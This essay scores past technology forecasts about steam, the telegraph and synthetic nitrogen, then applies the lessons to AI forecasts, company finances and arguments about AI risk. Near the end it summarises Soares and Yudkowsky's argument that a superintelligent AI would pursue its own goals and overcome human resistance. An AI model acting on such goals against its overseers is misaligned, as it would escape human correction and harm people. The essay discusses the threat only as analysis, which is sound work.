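People foresaw the effects of synthetic nitrogen on war much better than its effects on population or rivers. The table below sorts thirty forecasts by kind of claim, so that readers can see whether the other cases follow the same pattern. Technical claims concern what a machine or process could do. Claims about use concern what people would first do with it and what it would earn. Claims about indirect effects concern results that depended on how people responded. A dash means the forecaster said nothing definite enough to check.

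| Kind | Forecast | Direction | Size | Date | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Lardner, 1836: steamers cannot yet go straight to New York | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Technical | Renwick, 1836: a direct crossing in 12 to 15 days | Right | Right | – | Half right |
| Technical | Jevons, 1865: nothing better will replace coal | Wrong | – | – | Wrong |
| Technical | Bell, 1878: telephone exchanges will join homes, then cities | Right | – | – | Right |
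| Technical | Crookes, 1898: factories will fix nitrogen from the air | Right | – | – | Half right |
| Use | Traffic takers, 1836: revenue of six railways | Right | Close | Too early | Half right |
| Use | *The Times*, 1845: London will direct the country by telegraph | Right | – | Right | Right |
| Use | Johnson, 1840s: the telegraph cannot cover its costs | Wrong | – | – | Wrong |
| Use | Mania promoters, 1845: revenue of the new railways | Right | Wrong | Too early | Wrong |
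| Use | Morrison, 1846: railway profits will rival the interest on the national debt | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Use | *New York Tribune*, 1858: the first Atlantic cable will earn 20 percent | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Use | *Evening Post*, 1866: the Atlantic cable will even out prices | Right | – | Right | Right |
| Use | Haber, 1920: the world will need millions of tons of fixed nitrogen | Right | Too vague | – | Right |
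| War | Paixhans, 1822: shell guns on steamers will end Britain's naval lead | Half right | – | – | Half right |
| War | List, 1830s: railways will make attack hopeless and war rare | Wrong | – | – | Half right |
| War | Engels, 1887: a world war will kill eight to ten million soldiers | Right | Right | – | Right |
| War | Bloch, 1898: deadlock in trenches, then hunger and revolution | Right | Understated | – | Right |
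| War | Crookes, 1898: an enemy will try to cut off Britain's wheat | Right | – | – | Right |
| War | Ostwald, 1903: a blockade could stop a country making explosives | Right | Overstated | – | Right |
| Indirect | Malthus, 1821: population growth will slow in about a century | Right | – | Right | Wrong |
| Indirect | Ricardo, 1821: demand for labor will grow more slowly than capital | Right | – | – | Right |
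| Indirect | Macaulay, 1830: fifty million people, better fed and housed, in 1930 | Right | Right | Right | – |
| Indirect | Bennett, 1845: papers that only carry news will die | Wrong | – | – | Wrong |
| Indirect | Engels, 1845: an English revolution by about 1853 | Wrong | – | Wrong | Wrong |
| Indirect | Marx, 1853: railways will industrialize India | Right | Overstated | – | Wrong |
| Indirect | Morse, 1856: the telegraph will bring a firmer peace | Wrong | – | – | Wrong |
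| Indirect | Jevons, 1865: rapid growth in coal output will end within a century | Right | Right | Right | Half right |
| Indirect | Jevons, 1865: other countries will overtake Britain | Right | – | – | Half right |
| Indirect | Thomson, 1887: fast telegrams remove the need for an Irish parliament | Wrong | – | – | Wrong |
| Indirect | Crookes, 1898: a wheat shortage by about 1931 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

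Some of these scores are debatable. Cave Johnson, for example, was wrong about private telegraph companies but closer to the truth about post offices. Lardner's 1846 railway calculation is missing because he only stated what a 5 percent profit would require.

### Right direction, wrong cause

Nineteen of the thirty forecasts were right about the direction of the effect. The rate was only a little lower for indirect effects (six of eleven) than for the rest (thirteen of nineteen). The gap was much wider for causes, which nine of the other nineteen forecasts got right but only one of the eleven about indirect effects did, Ricardo's. The *Evening Post*'s forecast about prices could also be counted as a forecast of an indirect effect, which would narrow the gap slightly.

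A forecast that gets the direction right but the cause wrong can still lead people to prepare for the wrong problem. A mine owner who trusted Jevons in 1913 would have expected manufacturers to run short of cheap coal, and might have sunk new pits just before British mines began to lose customers.

Four of the six forecasts about war were right about both direction and cause. Ostwald and Crookes only had to ask how an enemy would exploit an obvious weakness. It was harder to tell whether a technology would make war more or less likely, and List and Morse got this wrong. Engels foresaw the First World War, but he argued from alliances and the arms race, not from any one invention.

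Ten forecasts included a figure for size, and six were close. Twelve gave a date, and six were right, though Malthus, Macaulay and Jevons were looking about a century ahead and had plenty of room for error. In five of the six misses, the event came later than predicted or never came. In the sixth, Lardner's forecast about Atlantic steamers, it came sooner.

### Promoters, doubters and experts

Promoters had a mixed record. Morse and the railway promoters of 1845 promised far too much. But Bell described the telephone network correctly while trying to raise money for it, and Ostwald had a commercial interest in the danger he described so well. The traffic takers of the 1830s also worked for promoters, but parliamentary precedent limited their forecasts to double the existing coach traffic. The engineers who estimated construction costs had more freedom, and their estimates were much less accurate.

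People who doubted the machines usually predicted badly, while those who doubted that machines would improve human behavior predicted well. The reviewer who wanted trains limited to eight or nine miles an hour looks foolish now, but the *Liverpool Mercury* and the *Daily News* look sensible for doubting that a telegraph cable would make nations friendlier.

Technical experts were most reliable on narrow questions of performance. Joshua Field's figure for the coal that marine engines burned was more accurate than Lardner's. But Elisha Gray, an expert on telegraphy, saw no commercial value in the telephone, and William Thomson, an expert on cables, misjudged Irish politics. The economists reasoned carefully about limits, but Malthus and Jevons underestimated how far people could get around them. Some of the best forecasts came from outsiders such as Morrison, a textile merchant, and Macaulay,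 an essayist and politician.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions about technology with what happened and also found that experts had little advantage. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the subject of the forecast. Outsiders aren't necessarily better, since they must have made many bad forecasts that hardly anyone now quotes.

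### Mistakes and their opposites

The most common mistake in the eight cases was a static baseline, the assumption that conditions would stay the same. Traffic takers assumed that railway traffic would stop growing after a year or so, Jevons assumed that the choice of fuels would not change, and Crookes assumed the same of wheat yields. Railway promoters in the 1860s assumed instead that traffic would rise every year, and their investors also lost money. In Wise's collection, predictions of change and predictions of no change did not differ significantly in accuracy.

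Jevons and Crookes projected continued growth in demand without allowing enough for substitution. Other forecasters confidently predicted the wrong substitute. Lardner, for example, expected electricity to make the steam engine obsolete. Crookes's critic in Popular Science Monthly did better by pointing out that farmers plant more wheat when the price rises, without claiming to know where or how. But growing more wheat takes time, so this argument offered little comfort in 1917, when ships were sinking and Britain had only weeks of food.

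Morse, Thomson and List each based a political forecast on faster messages or trains and gave too little weight to what governments and peoples wanted. Thomas Chalmers, by contrast, made so many allowances when writing about the limits every country faces that nothing could prove his forecast wrong.

Lardner in 1836 and Cave Johnson both judged a technology by its performance at the time. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg explains in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that this mistake is easy to make because new technologies usually start out in a very primitive form, and their uses depend on later improvements. In 1940 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences judged a gas turbine for aircraft impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with a little over one pound for existing engines. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4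 pounds per horsepower.

Rosenberg gives other reasons why uses are hard to foresee. An invention may need a second one that doesn't exist yet, as the laser needed good optical fiber before it could carry telephone calls. Many inventions begin as solutions to a narrow problem, and the steam engine was for a long time only a pump. People also tend to see a new system as a supplement to the old one. Manufacturers had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit of electric power, so about forty years passed between the first dynamos of the early 1880s and a measurable rise in productivity, and steam took even longer to have that effect.

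Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal", and some of the anecdotes are weaker than others. He says that in the 1830s and 1840s people thought of railways only as feeders for canals. That can't have been the general view in Britain, where canal companies fought the Liverpool and Manchester line as a competitor and traffic takers were planning for main lines between cities by 1832. He also treats the title of Bell's 1876 patent, which mentioned only telegraphy, as a sign that Bell was shortsighted, but two years later Bell was describing telephone exchanges to investors.

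### Sums that worked and sums that failed

Several of the best forecasters worked out what a trend would require and compared it with a total. Lardner did this for railway revenue in 1846, and Jevons did it for coal. But Crookes's forecast for wheat failed, even though he used the same method with at least as much care.

The difference arose partly because people could change some totals more easily than others. Lardner started from what the public already spent on railways, and nobody could make the public spend more than four times as much within a few years. Crookes's total was the land that farmers would plant, and they could plant more. His result was also much more sensitive to error than Jevons's. Fifty percent more coal would have lengthened Jevons's century by only about a tenth, whereas one more bushel of wheat an acre would have lengthened Crookes's thirty-three years by about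 a quarter.

Such calculations are more useful for ruling out outcomes than for predicting them. The economic historian Joel Mokyr makes a similar point about biology in a reply printed with Rosenberg's paper. Nobody can predict which species will evolve, but one can safely say that a 300-pound insect would not survive. Mokyr doesn't count this as prediction, but knowing that the new lines could not all be profitable would still have been worth a lot to a railway investor in 1846.

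Checking a claim against earlier experience also worked well and required no technical knowledge. The *Daily News* checked claims about the telegraph this way, and Macaulay did the same with claims about economic growth.

Luck also played a part, most clearly in how closely Morrison's figure matched the outcome. Several people in the table made both good and bad forecasts. Lardner was wrong about steamers but gave a good warning about railways ten years later. Engels was wrong about England in 1845 but right about Europe in 1887, and Jevons and Crookes each made both kinds of forecast in a single work. A forecaster's reasoning on a particular question therefore seems a better guide than a previous success.

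### Larger collections of forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser, who has researched old predictions for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave his general impressions in *Futurism's Track Record*. He thought educated opinion had nearly always underestimated what would become technically feasible. He thought futurists had judged feasibility much better, but had often expected advances too soon and had shown little ability to predict long-term social consequences or which inventions would sell.

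Muehlhauser gave no count, but Wise's results are consistent with Muehlhauser's view of social consequences. Fewer than half of the predictions Wise examined had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change.

In a more recent count, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reported scores that the consultancy Arb Research gave to predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers, not for being right. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and left out their stories. The scores cover predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. Karnofsky gives totals for all predictions and for those only about technical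 capabilities. Subtracting the second from the first gives the score for predictions that also involved the economy or culture.

| | Technical predictions | Predictions involving the economy or culture | All predictions, leaving out ambiguous ones and near misses | All predictions, counting those as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% | 32% | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 51% | 40% | 47% | 40% |
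| Heinlein | 41% | 19% | 32% | 28% |

All three writers did worse once the economy or culture came into it, although Asimov's technical score rests on only fifteen predictions.

Karnofsky considered the overall record "fine". He was answering people who doubted his own long-range forecasts about AI, so he had a reason to be generous. The last column shows how much the result depends on the grading. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assumed the author's average time horizon. Individual scores were also disputable. Arb first accepted Heinlein's forecast that a giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, then agreed to change the score after a reader objected in the comments on Karnofsky's post.

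Assessments of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions vary widely. Kurzweil rated 86 percent of his own predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. According to Karnofsky's summary, outside raters found about as many false as true for 2009, and almost three times as many false as true for 2019. A strict grader who gives credit only for exactly what Kurzweil wrote can score him below 10 percent.

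Some subjects also seem easier to forecast than others. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* examined 100 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Fewer than half came true in the twentieth century, but about 80 percent of those about computers and communication did.

### Which methods got the date right

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, studied professional forecasts rather than famous ones. Her team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts from sixteen documents, mostly reports by governments and international bodies, and could check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as a success if the error in its timing was at most 30 percent of the time from the forecast to the predicted date, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About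 35 percent of the forecasts they checked succeeded.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Describing trends without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. By subject, population forecasts had the highest success rate, at 41 percent, and economic forecasts the lowest, at 18 percent. The rate for technology was 37 percent. The economic forecasts may have done badly partly because few of them used numerical trends.

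The low score for experts is weak evidence, since 60 of those 61 forecasts came from a single 1964 report. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The thirty historical forecasts fit this loosely. Bell and Ostwald, who knew their subjects well, were right about what would happen but gave no dates, while Morrison based his date on a growing total.

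Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 percent of the time and concluded that every method beat guessing. Her test doesn't support that conclusion, because it checked only whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, and the experts scored below 21 percent. The estimate also assumes that an event was equally likely in any of 59 years. Muehlhauser (2019), who commissioned the study, says in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he does not find this baseline convincing.

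Mullins also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, which seems to contradict Muehlhauser's impression that futurists expect things too soon. But she could measure this only for the 236 forecasts that had come true by some date. Another 187 had no such date, often because the event had not happened. Leaving those out understates how often forecasters expected things too soon.

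### How much eight cases can prove

Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes, with supporters listing forecasts that look prescient and skeptics listing failures. The same objection applies to the thirty forecasts in the first table. They are not a random sample, several come from the same person, and a different selection would change the totals. Few of the forecasters said how confident they were, so it is impossible to tell whether they were overconfident or just unlucky.

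The choice of technologies also favors optimists, because steam, the telegraph and synthetic nitrogen all succeeded. Including airships would add a case in which the doubters were right. A reader commenting on *Futurism's Track Record* recalls that many people expected airships to capture cities and sink navies.

Even so, a well-documented case can show how an error arises. The traffic takers' method, which worked when there were few railways, failed when there were many because too many people were using it. An average success rate would not reveal that cause.

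Wise and Arb Research also found, in much larger collections, that people predict technical change better than its effects, so that finding does not depend on these eight cases. The finding about causes has no such support. Mullins's rule, for instance, checks only whether and when an event happened, so it would count Malthus's 1821 forecast as a success.

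## What carries over to forecasts about AI

Most recent forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can now write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks. Many of these forecasts include a number and a date, which few nineteenth-century predictions did, so they are easier to score. But most of those scored so far date from 2024 or later and looked only a year or two ahead.

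### The scores so far

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews eighteen months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting political events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If leaders promised something in six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have done well.

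In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored a scenario they had helped write, in which AI overtakes people at nearly everything during 2027. They found that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures, and later raised that figure to about 75 percent. The table combines some of their results with Todd's and with verdicts from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks famous public predictions.

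| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 (median): AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
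| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| *AI 2027*: score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: AI companies worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
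| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI makes radiologists obsolete | About 2021 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Most forecasters, 2025: no large effect yet on employment or national income | Late 2026 | Right |

The forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. More than a thousand researchers answered the 2024 survey, and their median date was 28 years too late. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". The survey respondents, Todd and Marcus made the same mistake as Lardner did about Atlantic steamers, judging what future machines would do by what existing ones could do. In most of the mistimed forecasts about steam, the telegraph and nitrogen, the event instead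 came later than predicted or never came.

Todd attributes part of his own error to arithmetic. A low benchmark score tends to grow by multiplication, so a rise from 2 percent to 4 is as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. A score that doubles every six months will go from 4 percent to 32 in a year and a half, but a forecaster who adds two points every six months will expect 10. Traffic takers made a similar mistake when they assumed railway traffic would double once and then stay level.

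AI forecasts do much worse in AI Forecast Ledger, where only one of the five predictions settled by August 2026 came true. But five is a very small sample, and the ledger deliberately collects "the loudest" predictions. The results also depend on how predictions are graded. Sam Altman predicted that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) would join the workforce in 2025, and the ledger counts this as a miss. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own forecast for the same year "fairly accurate", because they had described useful coding agents and personal assistants that few people used.

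Both collections could be right, since forecasters were too cautious about test scores and revenue, while several of the failed public promises were about jobs or AI surpassing people in general. This resembles the older pattern, in which people predicted technical change better than its effects, although with AI even the technical forecasts often got the size of the change badly wrong.

### Revenue, cost and profit

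In 1836, the promoters of six British railways forecast revenue fairly accurately, but their lines cost twice what the engineers had estimated. AI forecasters have mostly underestimated revenue. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents to one 2025 survey forecast about half of the leading companies' actual combined revenue. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

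Forecasters seem to have paid less attention to profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its results in November 2026, before selling shares to the public. The figures below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
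| Operating result | Profit of $974 million | Loss of $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, but expenses grew by more than revenue did between the two quarters. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power bought on short contracts, which cost much more than capacity reserved for years ahead. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) likewise says in its headline that the computing bill "erased its profit". But the expenses also included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

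In 1846 Lardner worked out how much the public would have to spend for the new railways to pay. The same method can be applied to Anthropic, which has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Spread evenly over ten years, it would be about $90 billion a year, and revenue would have to rise by about a third just to cover it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments that the total excludes.

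A rise of a third seems easy for a company whose revenue grew by 47 percent in three months. The Victorian public could not have quadrupled its spending on railways within a few years, but Anthropic's customers increased their spending by far more than that in a single year, so the same calculation rules out far fewer forecasts about AI.

The traffic takers' double counting may be a better guide to the danger. If several AI companies each plan for the same customers, their forecasts cannot all come true, however fast the market grows. Competition is already affecting prices. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

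AI investors also have less time to wait than railway shareholders did. The British railways eventually earned more than the enthusiasts of 1845 had hoped, largely on track they had already laid. Computer chips lose much of their value within a few years, so if demand for a data center arrives ten years late, the center will need new chips to meet it.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future earnings cannot justify, so measuring one requires forecasting growth. If a share pays $10 a year and investors want an 8 percent return, the share is worth $125 if the payment never grows and $250 if it grows by 4 percent a year forever. A price of $200 would therefore include a bubble under Darwin's method of valuing railway shares, which allowed for no growth, but would be a bargain if the payment grew by 4 percent a year.

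Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. They find prices best supported at companies that sell chips and other infrastructure, because these companies already have large revenues. They worry more about speculative data centers, AI startups with thin profits, and the valuations of private companies that develop models. They cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related investment will grow from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031.

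Wang and Chen call comparisons with earlier technology booms "useful but dangerous", and one attempt to forecast from such a comparison supports their warning. In *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*, Chelikavada and Bennett (2025) looked for patterns in scientific citations and share prices during the internet boom of 1994 to 2001, then tested them on AI from 2017 to 2024. The patterns did not hold for AI, and the researchers concluded that it was either a new form of bubble or no bubble at all. No event could prove that conclusion wrong, which is also true of Thomas Chalmers's remarks on the limits to growth.

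### More code, but not many more programs

Steam took decades to raise British productivity, and companies had to reorganize before they gained much from the telegraph. Programmers were among the first workers to use AI heavily, so their output gives an early test of whether AI will follow the same course. In a 2026 study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

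A calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose a team spends 100 hours on each release, 36 of them writing code and the rest deciding what to build, checking it and dealing with customers. If AI lets the team write code 2.8 times as fast, the coding takes 13 hours and the whole release takes 77. The team can then produce 30 percent more releases. Even if the coding took no time, the team could produce only 56 percent more.

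Other evidence suggests that counting code exaggerates the gain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, summarizes two studies in its *Notes*. In one, METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the changes by recent AI agents that had passed automatic tests. In the other, Thomas Kwa took Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, and argued that this plausibly made individual researchers a little more than twice as productive.

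The Victorian lesson therefore seems to apply to AI's use in software, at least for now, but it is little help in predicting how long the delay will last. AI may get better at checking code and choosing what to build, which would shrink the other 64 hours too.

The same caution applies to jobs. Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, has admitted that his forecast about radiologists was wrong. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, presents this as evidence that AI makes people more productive without eliminating their jobs. One profession over ten years is weak evidence for such a general claim. Railways at first created more work for horses, but motor vehicles later replaced most horses within a generation.

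### Extending a trend that has just bent

Companies build language models in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Afterward, reinforcement learning rewards it for solving problems and behaving well. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports OpenAI's record of how well its models had done at pretraining, measured by log-perplexity. A perfect predictor would score zero, and a model that gave every correct next piece a probability of one half would score 0.69, the natural logarithm of two.

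Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the trend at the end of 2025 would have had three years of steady figures and still been badly wrong within months.

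Whether the new trend will last depends on what caused it. AI may now be speeding up AI research, which would be a reason to expect the trend to continue. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), written anonymously on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, so that two years of ordinary human research took effect all at once. If so, the fast fall should end when OpenAI has caught up. Richard Price-Williams made a similar argument about Victorian coal output, whose growth did slow, though less steadily than he assumed.

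The bend might also come partly from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text, all from its own code. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how it divides text into pieces, which can affect the scores.

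Even a correct forecast of log-perplexity would not show what a model could do. By Mowshowitz's reading of the record, pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had similar pretraining results but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) published a similar record for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning entirely.

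Other measures date the acceleration differently.

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Length of task that AI can complete | Doubled every 7 months on the old estimate, about every 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025 |
| Four measures studied by Epoch AI | Three sped up when "reasoning" models arrived, one did not |
| Anthropic's own benchmark index | Improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 |
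| Two broad indexes of capability | No break to match the one in OpenAI's pretraining record |

The first row comes from *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's estimates, and the second from Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. For the third, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, but that METR had no decisive evidence. The last row comes from Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), which reports METR's suggestion that the measures disagree because some models make better use of a longer answer than others.

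In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

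Both statements can be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. But the October report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it included measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining success in an interview.

Extending numerical trends was the most successful method in Mullins's study of old forecasts, but it got the date right only about half the time. Todd improved his forecasts in late 2025 by accepting that the faster trend was real, where before he had often split the difference between it and the slower one. Neither rule would have predicted the break of February 2026. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027. Because he said only that it could, he would not be proved wrong if none came that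 year.

### Peace, abundance and ruin

Few people now promise that AI will end war, but some of the old reasoning survives. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that leaders make terrible decisions in wartime because they have little information and are under pressure. He expected AI advisers to improve those decisions and dramatically reduce deaths. His firm invests in AI companies, so, like Morse, he had a stake in the technology he praised.

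His argument assumes that the leaders want less bloodshed and that bad information keeps them from achieving it. Bismarck had excellent information in July 1870 and used the telegraph to provoke France. An AI adviser could help a government find a compromise, but it could equally help one that wanted a war to win it, and the enemy would have advisers too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more careful in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expected AI to greatly improve health and reduce poverty, but saw no strong reason to think it would favor democracy or peace. The *Liverpool Mercury* had similar doubts about the telegraph in 1858.

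Forecasts of abundance usually start from the cost of labor. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman argued that AI would do more and more of people's work, making goods cheap and the owners of companies and land rich. He proposed taxing companies and land, and estimated that within ten years the tax could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year. Unlike most such promises, this one gives an amount and a date, but it depends on a tax that Congress has not passed.

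Altman at least saw that abundance would not automatically reach everyone. Historians still argue about whether British wages kept up with output before 1840, and in Ricardo's example a machine reduced the fund for paying wages without reducing its owner's profit. A forecast that AI will make most people rich therefore also requires a forecast about taxes, ownership or the demand for labor, which is much harder to make.

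The best-known prediction of ruin comes from Nate Soares, who, according to Understanding AI, believes that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that developers cannot choose exactly what goals their AI systems end up with, and that a system much more capable than people would pursue its own goals, need resources that people also need, and be able to overcome any resistance.

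This argument resembles Morse's in moving from one technology to the fate of humanity. But Morse thought the telegraph would change what people wanted, while Soares and Yudkowsky think AI will have aims of its own. The usual reply, that governments and peoples decide how to use a machine, therefore assumes what they deny. Their forecast is comparable to the successful warnings of Ostwald and Crookes about what an enemy would do if they are right about AI's aims, but not if AI systems remain tools. Most of the dispute is about whether AI will have its own aims, which the history of steam or fertilizer cannot settle.

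The failure of earlier prophecies of doom is also weak evidence against forecasts that AI will cause human extinction. Southey, Engels and Crookes were wrong about disasters that people would have survived to write about, whereas nobody would be left to record that a forecast of extinction had been correct.

Soares and Yudkowsky's warning is conditional, as their title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows, and people may act on it. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures partly to help companies agree on common limits, and Kaplan wrote that companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. If such limits hold and no disaster follows, the warning will be as hard to judge as Crookes's. Its defenders will have to show that the limits changed what companies did and that the disaster would have happened without them.

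### Is AI a normal technology?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the main case for learning from history. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and the slow process of people and organizations adopting them. Methods can improve very fast while adoption takes decades, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous. Like Rosenberg, they note that factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric power.

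They also expect people to keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. The technology analyst Benedict Evans takes a similar middle position in Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*, where he calls AI "only the biggest thing since the iPhone".

The evidence on economic effects mostly fits their account so far. AI has solved problems that researchers expected to last until the 2050s, yet Todd agrees that it has had no large effect on employment or national income. The gap between code and releases also fits their account. But adoption has been quicker than many people expected. By Todd's figures, workers were using AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most forecasters had predicted 4 percent. Income from AI has also grown faster than the income of railway and telegraph companies, none of which multiplied an income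 of billions by twelve in a year.

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that earlier technologies are a poor comparison for one that can do research. Steam engines helped make more steam engines by pumping water out of the mines that supplied their coal, but they could not design better ones. If AI can design its successors, each improvement may bring the next one sooner, and periods of forty or eighty years taken from earlier technologies may be of little use in forecasting AI.

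Whether AI progress speeds up when AI systems do the research depends on how quickly that research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of a system's ability takes a year, and each doubling lets it do research twice as fast. If each doubling requires one and a half times as much research as the last, the second will take nine months and the third less than seven. If each requires three times as much, the second will take eighteen months and the third more than two years. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper on this question in METR's *Notes*, including whether the feedback could sustain itself.

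Malthus and Ricardo expected diminishing returns from land and underestimated how much new methods would offset them. Their mistake gives some reason not to assume that AI research will run into diminishing returns soon. It does not show that returns will increase, and AI experiments also need chips and electricity, which better reasoning cannot immediately supply. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so it may be hard to tell whether returns are diminishing or increasing even while it is happening.

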